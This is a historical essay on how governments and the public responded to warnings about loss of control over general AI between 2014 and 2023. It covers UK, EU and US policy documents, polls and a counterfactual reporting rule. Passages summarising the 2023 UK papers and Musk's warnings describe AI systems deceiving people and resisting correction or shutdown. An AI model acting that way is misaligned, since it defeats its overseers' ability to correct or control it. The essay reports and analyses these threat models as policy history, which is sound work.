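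The episode probably did most harm among people who remembered only the headline. As they saw it, OpenAI had called a program too dangerous to release and then released it to everyone nine months later, apparently without consequences. Researchers could check the reports and see that OpenAI had been less certain, but members of the public who heard the next warning were unlikely to read them.

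## What governments said between 2018 and 2021

Between 2018 and 2021, governments and their advisers dealt with general AI and the possibility of losing control of it in four ways. American guidance to regulators and the European Commission's proposed AI Act left the danger out. Boris Johnson, then the UK's prime minister, joked about it at the United Nations. A House of Lords committee and an EU expert group acknowledged it but gave it little or no priority. In September 2021, the UK government wrote that it took the risk seriously and listed some actions, mostly monitoring and research.

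### The House of Lords committee

In June 2017 the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, appointed a 13-member Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. Its report, *AI in the UK*, came out on 16 April 2018. According to UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), the members thought AI could give the economy a major boost and that the country should put ethics at the centre of AI's development. Lord Clement-Jones, the chairman, later told the House that the members had worked intensively for nine months and had largely agreed (Hansard (2018)).

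In their summary, the members wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". They had discussed superintelligent machines but believed that the "real" opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The word "real" suggests that they considered the danger from superintelligence imaginary, although they may have meant only that it was distant.

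The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, quoted this passage and objected to it in *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018). The writer asked rhetorically what sort of fantasist would think people had anything to fear from superintelligent machines, and answered with Stephen Hawking, who had died the month before.

The committee also proposed the principle that AI should never have the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people", as Rutland reported for Imperial College London in *UK can 'lead way on ethical AI'*. This would rule out some weapons and some dishonest software. It would do less about the danger Musk had described to the US governors, in which an AI deceives people without permission because deception helps it reach its goal.

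According to *Can we build AI that doesn't turn on us?* (2018), a post on the lawyers' website UK Human Rights Blog, the committee wanted a code of conduct partly to reduce "the risks of AI outstripping human intelligence". The post's subtitle asked whether it was already too late. In the same week, another reader of the committee's report complained that the committee had dismissed superintelligence.

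### The EU expert group's draft

The European Commission asked a group of 52 experts from companies, universities and other organisations to write ethics guidelines for AI. One of them was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre CSER, and two of the centre's researchers, Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, advised the group. People who had warned about advanced AI therefore took part in the work.

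The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published draft ethics guidelines on 18 December 2018, with a list of "critical concerns" that ended with the long term. The group acknowledged that all existing AI was narrow and that long-term concerns were speculative. It argued that Europe should still keep such scenarios in view and spend money on reducing the uncertainty, because their probability might be very low but the harm could in some cases be very high. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" had made much the same argument in 2015, using the example of insuring a house.

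Only one of the draft's three examples, a general AI that improves itself without supervision, closely matched what Hawking had warned about. In a footnote, the group explained that even if designers had given such a system human values with great care, nothing would guarantee that those values survived every redesign. Few newspaper readers had seen the problem explained this clearly in 2014.

The other examples were artificial consciousness and machines that make their own moral judgements. The group feared that conscious machines might suffer or need rights, and that moral machines might make it harder to hold people responsible. These are separate problems from loss of control, and putting all three under one heading may have made it easier for a member who found conscious machines far-fetched to reject the whole passage.

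The members had not agreed on the rest of the list either, which included covert identification of people, citizen scoring and autonomous weapons. But they described only the long-term passage as "highly controversial", and they asked the public to comment on it.

### Metzinger's account of the final guidelines

The final guidelines appeared in April 2019. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, criticised them that week in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* reprinted extracts, in which he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that they "ignore long-term risks". He was not proud of the compromise, though he considered it the best document of its kind in the world.

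Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, had worked with Metzinger on some passages late in the process. By his account, none of their work survived in the final version. Häggström (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted his verdict that the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed".

"Ignore" was too strong, because the group had kept a short paragraph on longer-term concerns and recommended that people reassess them regularly. But it weakened the warning by moving general AI and superintelligence to a footnote, where it added that many people considered them unrealistic. Long-term risks were not the only subject affected, as Metzinger's own list shows.

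Metzinger blamed industry. According to Times Higher Education, he told university leaders that companies hoping to profit from AI encouraged ethical debates to delay regulation, a practice he called "ethics washing". The draft confirms that a fuller passage existed and that members disagreed about it, but it does not record who objected or why. Company representatives may have wanted fewer worrying passages. Academics in the group may also have thought, as many AI researchers did, that general AI was too remote to belong in practical guidelines. Because Metzinger took part in the argument and lost, his account is good evidence that it took place but weaker evidence of his opponents' motives.

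The dispute continued after the Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, two ethicists from the group wrote that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

### Boris Johnson's terminators

Johnson addressed the UN General Assembly late in the evening on 24 September 2019. In *PM speech to the UN General Assembly*, Johnson (2019) asked whether AI would bring helpful robots to wash and care for old people or "pink eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". He also asked whether synthetic biology would repair people's livers or put "terrifying limbless chickens" on their tables, and whether nanotechnology would beat disease or leave tiny robots multiplying in human cells. Bill Joy had warned about much the same three technologies in 2000.

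Johnson then recalled Prometheus, whom Zeus punished for giving people fire, and the belief in 1829 that the human body could not withstand the speed of Stephenson's Rocket, an early steam locomotive. Next he turned to people who refuse vaccines. "I totally reject this anti-scientific pessimism," he said. He was explicitly criticizing the campaign against vaccines, but delegates could easily have concluded that fear of AI was the same kind of pessimism. The comparison would be a poor one, because doctors have extensive evidence that vaccines work, while nobody had evidence that people could control a machine more capable than themselves.

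Johnson spoke seriously about another way people could lose control of technology. He said people had been in charge of earlier inventions such as print and the steam engine, but that this was "not necessarily the case in the digital age". He described household devices that record everything their owners do, algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage or an operation, and governments that censor every conversation. He insisted that "digital authoritarianism" was an emerging reality and not "the stuff of dystopian fantasy". Huw Price and Hawking had defended their own warnings in a similar way, but Johnson was defending a warning about surveillance, and he mentioned terminators only as a joke.

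Johnson proposed "a common set of global principles" for new technology and invited the delegates to a summit in London the following year. He did not link either specifically to general AI.

The speech drew "laughs and baffled looks from delegates", according to Dawn's *Limbless chickens, killer robots* (2019), a report from the news agency AFP. As in 2014, the headline mentioned the robots but not the request.

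### American guidance and the proposed AI Act

American officials in these years worried more about excessive regulation. An executive order of February 2019 directed the White House budget office to write guidance for federal agencies on regulating AI. In the final version, of November 2020, the office warned agencies not to hold back innovation needlessly. It limited the guidance to narrow AI and explicitly excluded general AI. This limit was reasonable for agencies that approve medical devices or drones, since nobody was asking them to approve a general AI, but the guidance gave no agency the job of watching for one.

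The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, delivered its final report in March 2021. Its main concern was competition with China, and it urged the United States to stay ahead. Nate Soares of MIRI had asked the White House in 2016 to discourage races of this kind. On human control, the commission recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

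A month later the European Commission proposed its AI Act, which would sort AI systems by the danger each use posed to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It would ban a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for others, such as software for choosing job applicants.

The proposal required that people be able to oversee and stop a high-risk system. This was a sensible rule for the software of 2021, which did not try to prevent anyone from switching it off. In 2016, Bostrom's institute had asked the White House for research on how to ensure that more capable systems would not try to prevent it either. The proposal also classified systems by use, which suits narrow AI much better than general AI, because general AI by definition has no single use.

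### The UK's sentence about general AI

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), a ten-year plan, contained the strongest official statement of the period. In it, ministers wrote that the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. "Non-aligned" means that the system's goals do not match what people want. The government published the strategy on 22 September 2021, almost exactly two years after Johnson's speech, while he was still prime minister.

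In the strategy, the government also acknowledged that general AI "may seem like a science fiction concept", but said concern about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". It linked to the 2016 MIT Technology Review article in which Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell said AI experts were worried. The government said it was critical to watch how AI developed, take the possibility of general AI seriously and steer the technology in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction".

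The same page contains several qualifications. The government's "first focus" was on existing systems. It noted that AI researchers had been making promises since the 1950s, but the results had always remained "about 20 years away". It also expected AI to change society long before any system "wakes up", a phrase that reflects how films portray the danger.

Two of the ten actions in the chapter on governing AI were about long-term or catastrophic risk:

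- The Office for AI, the government team responsible for AI policy, would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term safety and risks. This included checking how much technical expertise the government had.
- The government would work with defence and security officials and leading researchers "to understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks".

In a separate timetable, the UK government promised to set up "horizon scanning", or regular monitoring for early signs of trouble, within six months. It also wanted "a more precise and timely approach" to following progress in AI. In 2016 the White House had also wanted to monitor progress, but the UK went further by assigning a named office to assess the risks.

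These actions would have given officials more information, but none required AI companies to provide it, and the strategy proposed no duty to report on the most advanced systems. The government also did not say what it would do if the monitoring revealed a danger. It did mention the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers block company takeovers, as a way to deal with "a small number of potentially concerning actors". That power helps against a hostile buyer but is of little use if a British AI company itself builds something it cannot control.

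The rest of the strategy was largely about growth. The government wanted more AI researchers, more investment and "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world". As with the White House's plans in 2016, this could leave less time for safety research, and the government did not say whether growth or safety should come first if they conflicted.

### Who argued for the sentence, and what followed

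The government did not say who had proposed the sentence about non-aligned AI. It credited the AI Council, an advisory body of leaders from industry, universities and the public sector, with a "central role in gathering evidence". In January 2021 the council had published a roadmap with 16 recommendations, chiefly that the country should have a national AI strategy. The council and the Alan Turing Institute also surveyed people who worked in the field. The sentence could have reached the strategy through the council, its roadmap or the survey.

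The link to Dafoe and Russell's article shows that at least one person who worked on the text knew their argument and thought it helped counter the suspicion that only cranks worried about general AI. The article had done little to change policy when it appeared five years earlier, but it was available when officials needed a respectable source.

In 2023, two years after the strategy, the UK founded the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, to examine the most advanced systems. In January 2026 a speaker in the House of Lords quoted the institute's warning that the worst case could be a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" over advanced AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. The strategy may have helped lead to the institute, but much else had happened in AI by 2023, so the timing alone does not show that it did.

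Legislation took longer. On 22 January 2026, more than four years after the strategy, Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, a peer from the governing Labour Party, asked a minister about the government's promise "to consult and legislate" on general AI and superintelligence (Hansard, 2026).

### AlgorithmWatch's claim about the official record

In April 2026 Kayser-Bril, a journalist at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, argued that governments had hardly considered existential risk from AI until AI companies promoted the idea. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), he wrote that a few years earlier "AI risks" had meant "actual, proven risks" to policymakers, and that documents from the US government, "e.g. from 2016", and the European Commission, "e.g. from 2021", never listed societal collapse among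 them.

Kayser-Bril's claim about the United States is wrong if it includes the White House report of October 2016, which described the fear that humans might go extinct and then set it aside. He could reply that mentioning a fear is different from listing it as a risk. That would make his wording accurate but weaken his argument, because officials who explain why they are not acting on a danger have clearly heard of it.

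The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but not societal collapse. The Commission's own expert group had discussed self-improving general AI in 2018, however, so the idea was familiar in Brussels.

He did not mention the UK, whose 2021 strategy contradicts his broader statement about policymakers, or California, whose legislature endorsed principles on existential risk in 2018.

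Kayser-Bril used these details to argue that AI companies exaggerate future dangers so that discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms seem small and only the companies seem able to control their products. He compared them with the tobacco industry, which fought regulation by a different method, casting doubt on the evidence of harm. His main evidence comes from 2023. In March, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium, but none of them observed it. In September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and a few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken the AI Act.

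Companies may well have gained from the warnings in 2023, but they did not have to introduce the idea to governments. Metzinger complained in 2019 that industry had too much control over a process that weakened the passages on long-term risk, whereas Kayser-Bril thinks industry put long-term risk at the centre of the debate. Both could be right about their own period. Companies that wanted to avoid regulation in 2019 might have preferred a vague text, and by 2023 some of them might have preferred a debate about distant risks. If so, the attention officials pay to extinction is a poor measure of companies' influence.

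AlgorithmWatch is milder in its own statement, saying it takes long-term risks seriously but objects when general AI and superintelligence receive "outsized attention". Between 2018 and 2021, these two topics received a few paragraphs in documents mainly about economic growth, privacy and bias.

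## Would earlier advocacy have been dismissed as science fiction?

By the end of 2021 several governments had mentioned general AI in official documents, but none required the companies trying to build it to do anything about the danger. Many people who feared the danger had concentrated on research and done little public campaigning. When governments began to discuss it at length in 2023, some of these people wondered whether they should have campaigned earlier. One defence of their choice is that nobody would have listened, because the idea sounded too much like science fiction.

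### Who would have asked whom for what

"Earlier advocacy" covers both public warnings and lobbying, and the success or failure of the first is a poor guide to that of the second. A physicist who warns newspaper readers about a danger needs only their attention, while a lobbyist who brings a legislator a draft bill needs votes and has to win them against everyone the bill would inconvenience.

"Dismissed as science fiction" is also vague. It describes Boris Johnson's joke about terminators, but not the White House's response in 2016, when officials set out the argument and explained why they ranked other problems higher. It also doesn't describe the objection of Governor Doug Ducey, who told Musk in 2017 that it was too early to write rules. An advocate would have failed to get action in all three cases, but would have needed to respond differently to each. A more sober presentation might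 have prevented the joke. Changing the White House's ranking would have required showing that general AI was closer than officials thought, and answering Ducey would have required describing a rule that was harmless if the fear proved wrong.

Few of the warnings between 2014 and 2021 proposed anything a legislator could have voted on. Hawking and the signatories of the 2015 open letter wanted research. MIRI advised the White House against broad regulation, and OpenAI wanted governments to monitor AI but did not propose a law. Musk asked for a regulator without saying what companies would have to tell it. The clearest demand, a treaty on autonomous weapons, concerned a different danger, and the principles that California endorsed in 2018 were not binding. There is hardly any evidence about whether a well-prepared lobbyist could have changed the law, though there is plenty about whether famous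 people could attract attention.

### Reasons to expect dismissal

Officials often brought up science fiction themselves. The White House partly attributed the fear of superintelligence to it, and the UK government conceded in 2021 that general AI might seem like science fiction. Officials still made the comparison after much more capable systems arrived. According to the House of Lords Library, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, raised the possibility of AI systems evading human control in his annual threat update in October 2025. He added, "I am not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios."

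However, McCallum and the 2021 strategy both used the disclaimer to introduce a warning. Officials evidently expected some listeners to think of films, and they gave the warning anyway. A reference to science fiction in an official document is therefore good evidence that the association was embarrassing, but weaker evidence that it stopped officials from acting.

A more serious obstacle was that nobody could show officials a system like the one in the warnings. ChatGPT, which introduced much of the public to language models, came out only on 30 November 2022. Some people who work on AI safety have since suggested that people worry about advanced AI roughly in proportion to how seriously they take general AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two early signatories of the 2015 letter, became more concerned as they came to take general AI more seriously. Stuart Russell, who worried early,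 is an exception, as are enthusiasts who expect general AI soon and welcome it. But if the pattern is broadly right, officials before 2022 were unmoved mainly because they thought general AI was decades away, and a better-worded warning would not have changed that.

Advocates also disagreed about what to ask for. Ducey and his fellow governor John Hickenlooper both asked Musk what policymakers should do, as anyone who found a warning plausible naturally would. Someone who was pessimistic about government action from about 2018 to 2021 later explained that he had known of no policy that seemed likely to help, and that he had distrusted colleagues who sought influential jobs without knowing what they would do in them.

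Some of those who feared general AI had a further reason not to lobby. In the early 2000s, many of them assumed that a brilliant idea would matter more than money or equipment, so one talented programmer might build the first general AI in a basement. If an intelligence explosion then followed within days, no inspector would have had time to intervene. People who expected this saw little point in regulating large companies. Their silence reflects their beliefs about AI and is not evidence of how legislators would have responded.

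### Reasons to think officials would have listened

The strongest evidence that earlier advocacy would not have been automatically dismissed is that some officials did listen to warnings before ChatGPT was released. Hickenlooper repeated Musk's argument for early regulation on national radio, and the UK government wrote in 2021 that it took the long-term risk from non-aligned general AI seriously. The UK statement is especially informative because it appeared in an official strategy for economic growth, under a prime minister who had joked about terminators two years earlier.

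These audiences were favourable, though, and the messages were undemanding. Hickenlooper did not have to vote on anything, and the British sentence imposed no costs on any company. A lobbyist whose request affected someone's business would have met more resistance.

### What the public thought

Two series of American polls suggest that ordinary people did not find the danger of advanced AI absurd. If they had, legislators would have had a good reason to avoid the subject.

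Monmouth University pollsters telephoned 1,005 adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, four months after Hawking's BBC interview. They asked how worried people were that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Sixteen per cent were very worried and 28% were somewhat worried. Only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, and 30% did not recognise the term at all. The poll's margin of error was 3.1 percentage points.

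People who had heard a lot were about as worried as those who had heard nothing, so news coverage probably did not create the worry. Pessimism about AI was also much older than the warnings. In a 1987 poll by another firm, 39% of Americans expected AI to do society more harm than good, and 20% expected more good than harm. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, the figures were 42% and 11%.

Among people with no more than a high school education, 54% were worried about human existence, compared with 28% of college graduates. Most officials, journalists and scientists are graduates, so advocates had to persuade people from the group that was least worried. This may help explain how educated commentators could regard the fear as fringe when more than two in five Americans said they shared it.

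Monmouth University (2023) repeated the questions between 26 and 30 January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. It polled 805 adults, with a margin of error of 5.7 points.

| Answer | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard the term "artificial intelligence" | 70% | 91% |
| Had heard a lot about recent developments | 12% | 35% |
| Expected AI to do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| Thought it would hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |
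| Were very or somewhat worried about a threat to human existence | 44% | 55% |

The 11-point rise in the last row is probably real. The margin of error for the difference between the two polls is about 6.5 points, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squared margins. The true margin is slightly larger, because Monmouth did not adjust the 2015 margin for the design of its sample, but it would still be well below 11 points.

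It is less clear that ChatGPT caused the rise. The polls were eight years apart, and much else happened in between. In 2023, the pollsters also asked about ChatGPT, student cheating and a possible federal regulator just before the question about human existence. They asked none of this in 2015. These extra questions may have made some people more anxious.

The 2023 poll also shows that worry and support for regulation do not always go together. A federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines was favoured by 55% and opposed by 41%. Adults under 35 were the least worried about AI threatening human existence, at 46%, but the most supportive of an agency, at 76%. Among those aged 55 and over, 61% were worried, yet slightly less than half of all adults aged 35 and over wanted the agency. A campaign that frightened people might therefore not have gained many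 supporters for a regulator.

Allan Dafoe, who had joined Russell in replying to Oren Etzioni in 2016, and Baobao Zhang asked more detailed questions in a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults (*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, 2019). Eighty-two per cent agreed that AI, robots or both required careful management, and only 6% disagreed. Support was strong, but hardly anyone would reject that statement, and agreeing with it committed respondents to nothing.

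Zhang and Dafoe found much less sense of urgency. They listed 15 possible global disasters and asked each person to rate the likelihood and severity of five of them over the next ten years. On average, people rated harm from AI and harm from synthetic biology among the less likely and less severe. They rated natural disasters, cyber attacks and extreme weather as both more likely and more severe.

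The survey also covered 13 problems that governments and companies might have to manage. People considered all of them at least somewhat important, but rated surveillance, fake content, cyber attacks and data privacy highest. They thought an accident with a critical AI system that killed at least a tenth of humanity was among the problems least likely to affect many people.

The public expected advanced AI sooner than most experts did, so a belief that it was far away is unlikely to explain any dismissal of early warnings. In *High-level machine intelligence*, the chapter of the Center for the Governance of AI's survey about the long term, the median respondent saw a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance that machines would meet a somewhat stricter definition by 2061.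 The chapter also reports that 34% of the public expected such machines to harm humanity in the long run, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", which the question linked to possible human extinction.

Zhang and Dafoe cautioned against taking such probabilities literally. The average answers implied that about eight of the 15 global disasters would happen within ten years. People may choose something near the middle of a scale when they have no firm opinion. Still, the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that the public regarded powerful AI as fantasy. Many Americans seem to have found the danger believable but had more pressing concerns.

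Zhang and Dafoe also came close to testing how people responded to such warnings. They told people that the United States and China were beginning an arms race in AI, and gave some of them a short news article. One version quoted Musk and said the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. Another gave the same warning but quoted Hawking on using AI for the good of all people instead of destroying civilisation. A third quoted a national security official who wanted to stay ahead of China. Everyone then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China.

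The version with Musk slightly reduced support for military investment. The versions with Hawking and the official did not change people's views on either policy. One short article is a weak stimulus, and the policies concerned an arms race rather than the regulation of companies. But the result fits the history of the warnings, in which people could accept that civilisation was in danger without drawing any conclusion about a particular policy.

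It is also doubtful that public support would have helped much. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a later paper on the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe noted that public opinion had influenced American policy on immigration, trade and climate change but had "not shaped much" of the discussion of AI. Only 26% of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI, compared with 41% for technology companies in general, so anyone who campaigned for a federal regulator in 2018 would also have had to defend the government's ability to manage AI.

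### What the people who feared AI said later

In 2023, people who worked on AI safety or followed it closely argued online about why nobody had prepared a public campaign ten or fifteen years earlier. They gave several incompatible answers.

Some rejected the premise, pointing out that within months of ChatGPT's release the danger had become a fairly respectable concern, prominent researchers had signed a statement about extinction, and the UK was funding safety research. They credited this to twenty years of books, conferences and research posts, which they thought had supplied the arguments and experts that officials needed in 2023.

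The groundwork was available in 2023, but that does not show it was necessary. A sceptic made this point in 2026, in a discussion of Dylan Matthews's admission that he had been wrong to dismiss AI. *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had spread the idea of dangerous machines long before, the sceptic noted, and recent progress in AI might have prompted the same official statements without any safety movement. This is plausible for general unease, which the 1987 poll had already found, but less plausible for the details. The films showed audiences that machines might turn on people, but not how a badly chosen goal gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off. That reasoning came from researchers, and British officials used it in 2023.

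Others thought that an early campaign plan would have gone out of date every couple of years. Nobody knew in advance which policies would make sense or which objections critics would raise, and voters cared far more about the economy and health care. The history of the field supports this view for slogans and detailed policies. A campaigner in 2016 would have prepared to talk about programs that played Go, and would have had to start again with language models. But some preparation lasts longer, because a civil servant who has met a competent researcher can call that person years later about a quite different system.

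Another explanation was a shortage of people. A former researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute recalled that around 2019 colleagues foresaw a damaging quarrel between researchers who studied AI's present harms and those who studied its future ones. They thought of remedies, such as attending one another's conferences, but nobody had time to organise them. The philosopher Toby Ord was busy writing *The Precipice*, a book about existential risks that, by this account, people at the United Nations later read. If so, writing the book may have been the more effective form of advocacy, even though many in the field in 2019 would have considered approaching the UN a waste of time.

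Not everyone regretted the caution. Some feared that a mass movement would attract people who misunderstood the problem, or would make clear thinking harder. Premature alarms might also have damaged advocates' credibility, as critics who accused OpenAI of crying wolf believed. A warning that people believe can also do more harm than one they ridicule, because someone who hears that AI will be immensely powerful may decide to build it first. Several people in these discussions suspected that early concern about safety had helped create OpenAI and speed up the competition.

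The most direct reassessment came from an OpenAI employee, who wrote that the people most worried about AI had been far too pessimistic about governments before ChatGPT. The employee also thought that the current interest in regulation had not been feasible until ChatGPT appeared. These views are compatible, because the pessimists were wrong to predict that governments would never respond but may have been right that lobbying in 2018 would have achieved little.

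One former pessimist agreed that he had been wrong to accept the argument that no advance in AI would alarm people enough to change the situation, because ChatGPT had done so. But he thought it was too early to celebrate, since governments might still intervene in ways that made matters worse.

One researcher also misjudged the timing, assuming that the AI safety community would strengthen its demands gradually as more people became convinced. The sudden change surprised him, and he wished advocates had prepared bolder proposals. Another had anticipated the shift and held back a finished paper for months so that he could publish it after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model. He evidently believed that readers would be more receptive to the same argument once they had seen a new system.

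### The British papers of October 2023

British officials wrote about the danger both before and after ChatGPT, so comparing the two can show what changed. In October 2023, shortly before hosting an international summit on AI safety, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on the most capable general-purpose systems. *Frontier AI* named the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples, and said that the systems' abilities "have appeared faster than we expected."

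UK officials described loss of control at some length but did not endorse the fear. According to the extracts in *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”*, they reported that many experts thought loss of control was a real possibility and could be permanent and catastrophic. The officials also called it a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 for a more detailed accompanying paper. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future systems that were misaligned or inadequately controlled. It added that many experts thought the likelihood very low and saw few plausible ways for it to happen. This is close to Jaan Tallinn's modest claim in 2012 that nobody knew the probability but it was above zero.

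The authors set out three ways in which a catastrophe might occur:

- An AI system that improves itself pursues its goal in a way that harms people, and avoids correction or being switched off.
- One company gains such a lead that its model controls several vital systems, which then fail together.
- People gradually hand over important decisions until they cannot do without machines they no longer fully understand.

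Anyone who had followed the earlier warnings would have recognised most of this. Bostrom and Russell had raised the first possibility, and Bill Joy had described the third in 2000. The authors also repeated part of the White House's 2016 reasoning, that work on present harms was likely to be good preparation for some future ones. They warned that many experts who said general AI was imminent had a commercial interest in it. Estimates of when general AI might arrive ranged from 2025 to never.

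Neither paper was a statement of government policy. But on 26 October Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, gave a speech on the subject at the Royal Society. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he described himself as "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. According to the transcript in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, he also said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and then told people not to lose sleep over it.

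The press was still joking in 2023, when Heale's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for the prime minister. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* quoted experts who repeated an old objection, that the government was paying too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to existing harms. The summit went ahead anyway, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) include one on loss of control.

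The official position had changed less than the attention it received. In 2021 the government had already written that it took the long-term risk seriously, which is at least as strong as "insufficient evidence to rule out". In 2023 the subject received a prime minister's speech, two long papers and a session at an international summit, rather than a few sentences in a strategy. Of the four parts of reception, belief had changed a little and priority a great deal. The remaining jokes and objections did not prevent this, which suggests that ridicule had never been the main obstacle.

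### Why it is hard to say what made the difference

One explanation is that people could now use the products. *Frontier AI* began with what existing systems could do, such as write computer programs and pass school exams, before discussing the dangers. A minister no longer had to imagine a machine that answered questions on any subject. Monmouth found that 60% of Americans had heard of products like ChatGPT within two months of its release.

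The people giving the warnings, or at least the statements they were willing to sign, had also changed. Many leading researchers signed the 2015 letter, but it mentioned only "potential pitfalls", while the 2023 statement that Sunak quoted mentioned extinction. A politician who repeated the 2023 statement could cite hundreds of specialists, whereas in 2014 he would have been citing Hawking and Musk.

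The third possible cause is the earlier warnings, which had given officials a vocabulary, a body of research and people to consult. The reviewers of *Frontier AI* included Bengio, the safety researcher Paul Christiano and Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report on the staged release of GPT-2. Many researchers had mocked that release in 2019, but four years later the government wanted Solaiman's advice.

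A comparison of 2021 with 2023 cannot show whether an increase in official attention was due to one of these causes or a combination, because they all grew stronger over the same period. They also influenced one another. Better products made Hinton and Bengio more worried, and their worry gave older arguments more authority. Some of the people who built the products had joined the field because of the earlier warnings.

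The years from 2014 to 2021 roughly show how the warnings were received without ChatGPT. Famous people and leading researchers spoke out, and governments responded with a few paragraphs and some research. Capable products, or something else that arrived with them, were therefore probably necessary for the level of attention in 2023. This does not show that products would have been sufficient by themselves. Testing that would require observing a country where ChatGPT appeared but nobody had spent twenty years discussing superintelligence.

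Even this comparison is imperfect. GPT-3, a much more capable successor to GPT-2, already existed when the UK government published its 2021 strategy, and it had changed the minds of some people in the field. More importantly, there was no well-organised campaign for a specific law on general AI before 2022, so the comparison cannot show what one would have achieved.

Drafts and emails from inside governments might help, since they could show who proposed a sentence and what colleagues objected to. Historians could also compare countries. Britain had research institutes devoted to existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge, and it hosted the 2023 summit, as one would expect if groundwork mattered. But Britain also had DeepMind and a prime minister interested in technology, so one country's example proves little.

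### A reporting rule in 2017

To see the uncertainty, suppose that in 2017 someone had asked Congress to require developers to report large training runs, measured by the number of calculations the computers perform while the program learns from its data. A company that planned to exceed a certain number would have had to tell a federal office what it was training and how it would test the result.

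There is no sign that anyone involved in the warnings of 2014 to 2017 made this proposal. In 2023, the British annex listed "Requiring reporting of training of large-scale models" among possible measures. The proposal is a useful test because it would have given officials the insight that Musk wanted without stopping anyone's work.

Journalists would almost certainly have reported the proposal if Musk had made it, since they covered his vaguer request to the governors. It is less certain that readers would have learned what the proposal was. Some reporters had turned the 2015 call for research into a demand for regulation, and few noticed that OpenAI, when it announced GPT-2, wanted governments to monitor AI. The headlines might well have been about Musk, killer robots and new rules. If an unknown academic had made the proposal, it might have appeared only in specialist publications, but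 that is conjecture.

Getting people to believe in the rule would have been harder, because it rests on two claims. The first is that advanced AI might be dangerous. Monmouth's 2015 poll suggests that more than two in five Americans would have been open to this, though the White House had recently advised that it should have little influence on current policy. The second, that the size of a training run is a good sign of what a system will be able to do, was much less familiar in 2017. When researchers told the White House in 2016 how to recognise that general AI was approaching, they described what systems might do, not how much computing power they used. People who expected a lone genius in a basement to build dangerous AI would have thought the rule missed the danger entirely. Whoever proposed the rule would therefore have had to persuade many people who already shared the fear.

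The record suggests that a reporting rule would have been a low priority. Americans in 2018 ranked AI low among global risks, and the governors who questioned Musk asked mostly about other subjects. Companies would have objected that reports might expose trade secrets. But a rule that affected only a few laboratories would have cost little, and MIRI's advice against broad regulation did not exclude such a narrow rule. A sponsor might have added it to a larger bill on jobs and competition, where hardly anyone would have noticed it. No source shows that a legislator would have been willing to do so.

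As for action, the nearest comparison is the FUTURE of AI Act, which members of Congress introduced that December. It failed even though it would only have created an advisory committee with no power to compel answers from companies. A bill that did compel answers would probably have met more opposition. But many bills die because nobody spends effort on them, and there is no evidence of a determined campaign for the FUTURE of AI Act. Its failure is a reason to doubt that a stronger bill would have passed, but it doesn't prove that passage was impossible.

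If Congress had passed the rule, the threshold would soon have needed revision. According to *Frontier AI*, the computing used in training grew by a factor of 55 million in a decade. At a steady rate, that means doubling roughly every 4.7 months, or growing by a factor of about 44,000 in six years. A limit set at the size of the largest training run in 2017 would have been tens of thousands of times too low to single out the leading laboratories by 2023. At first, a dollar limit high enough to exempt university researchers might well have missed GPT-2, the model that OpenAI was afraid to publish, because it cost perhaps $50,000 to train.

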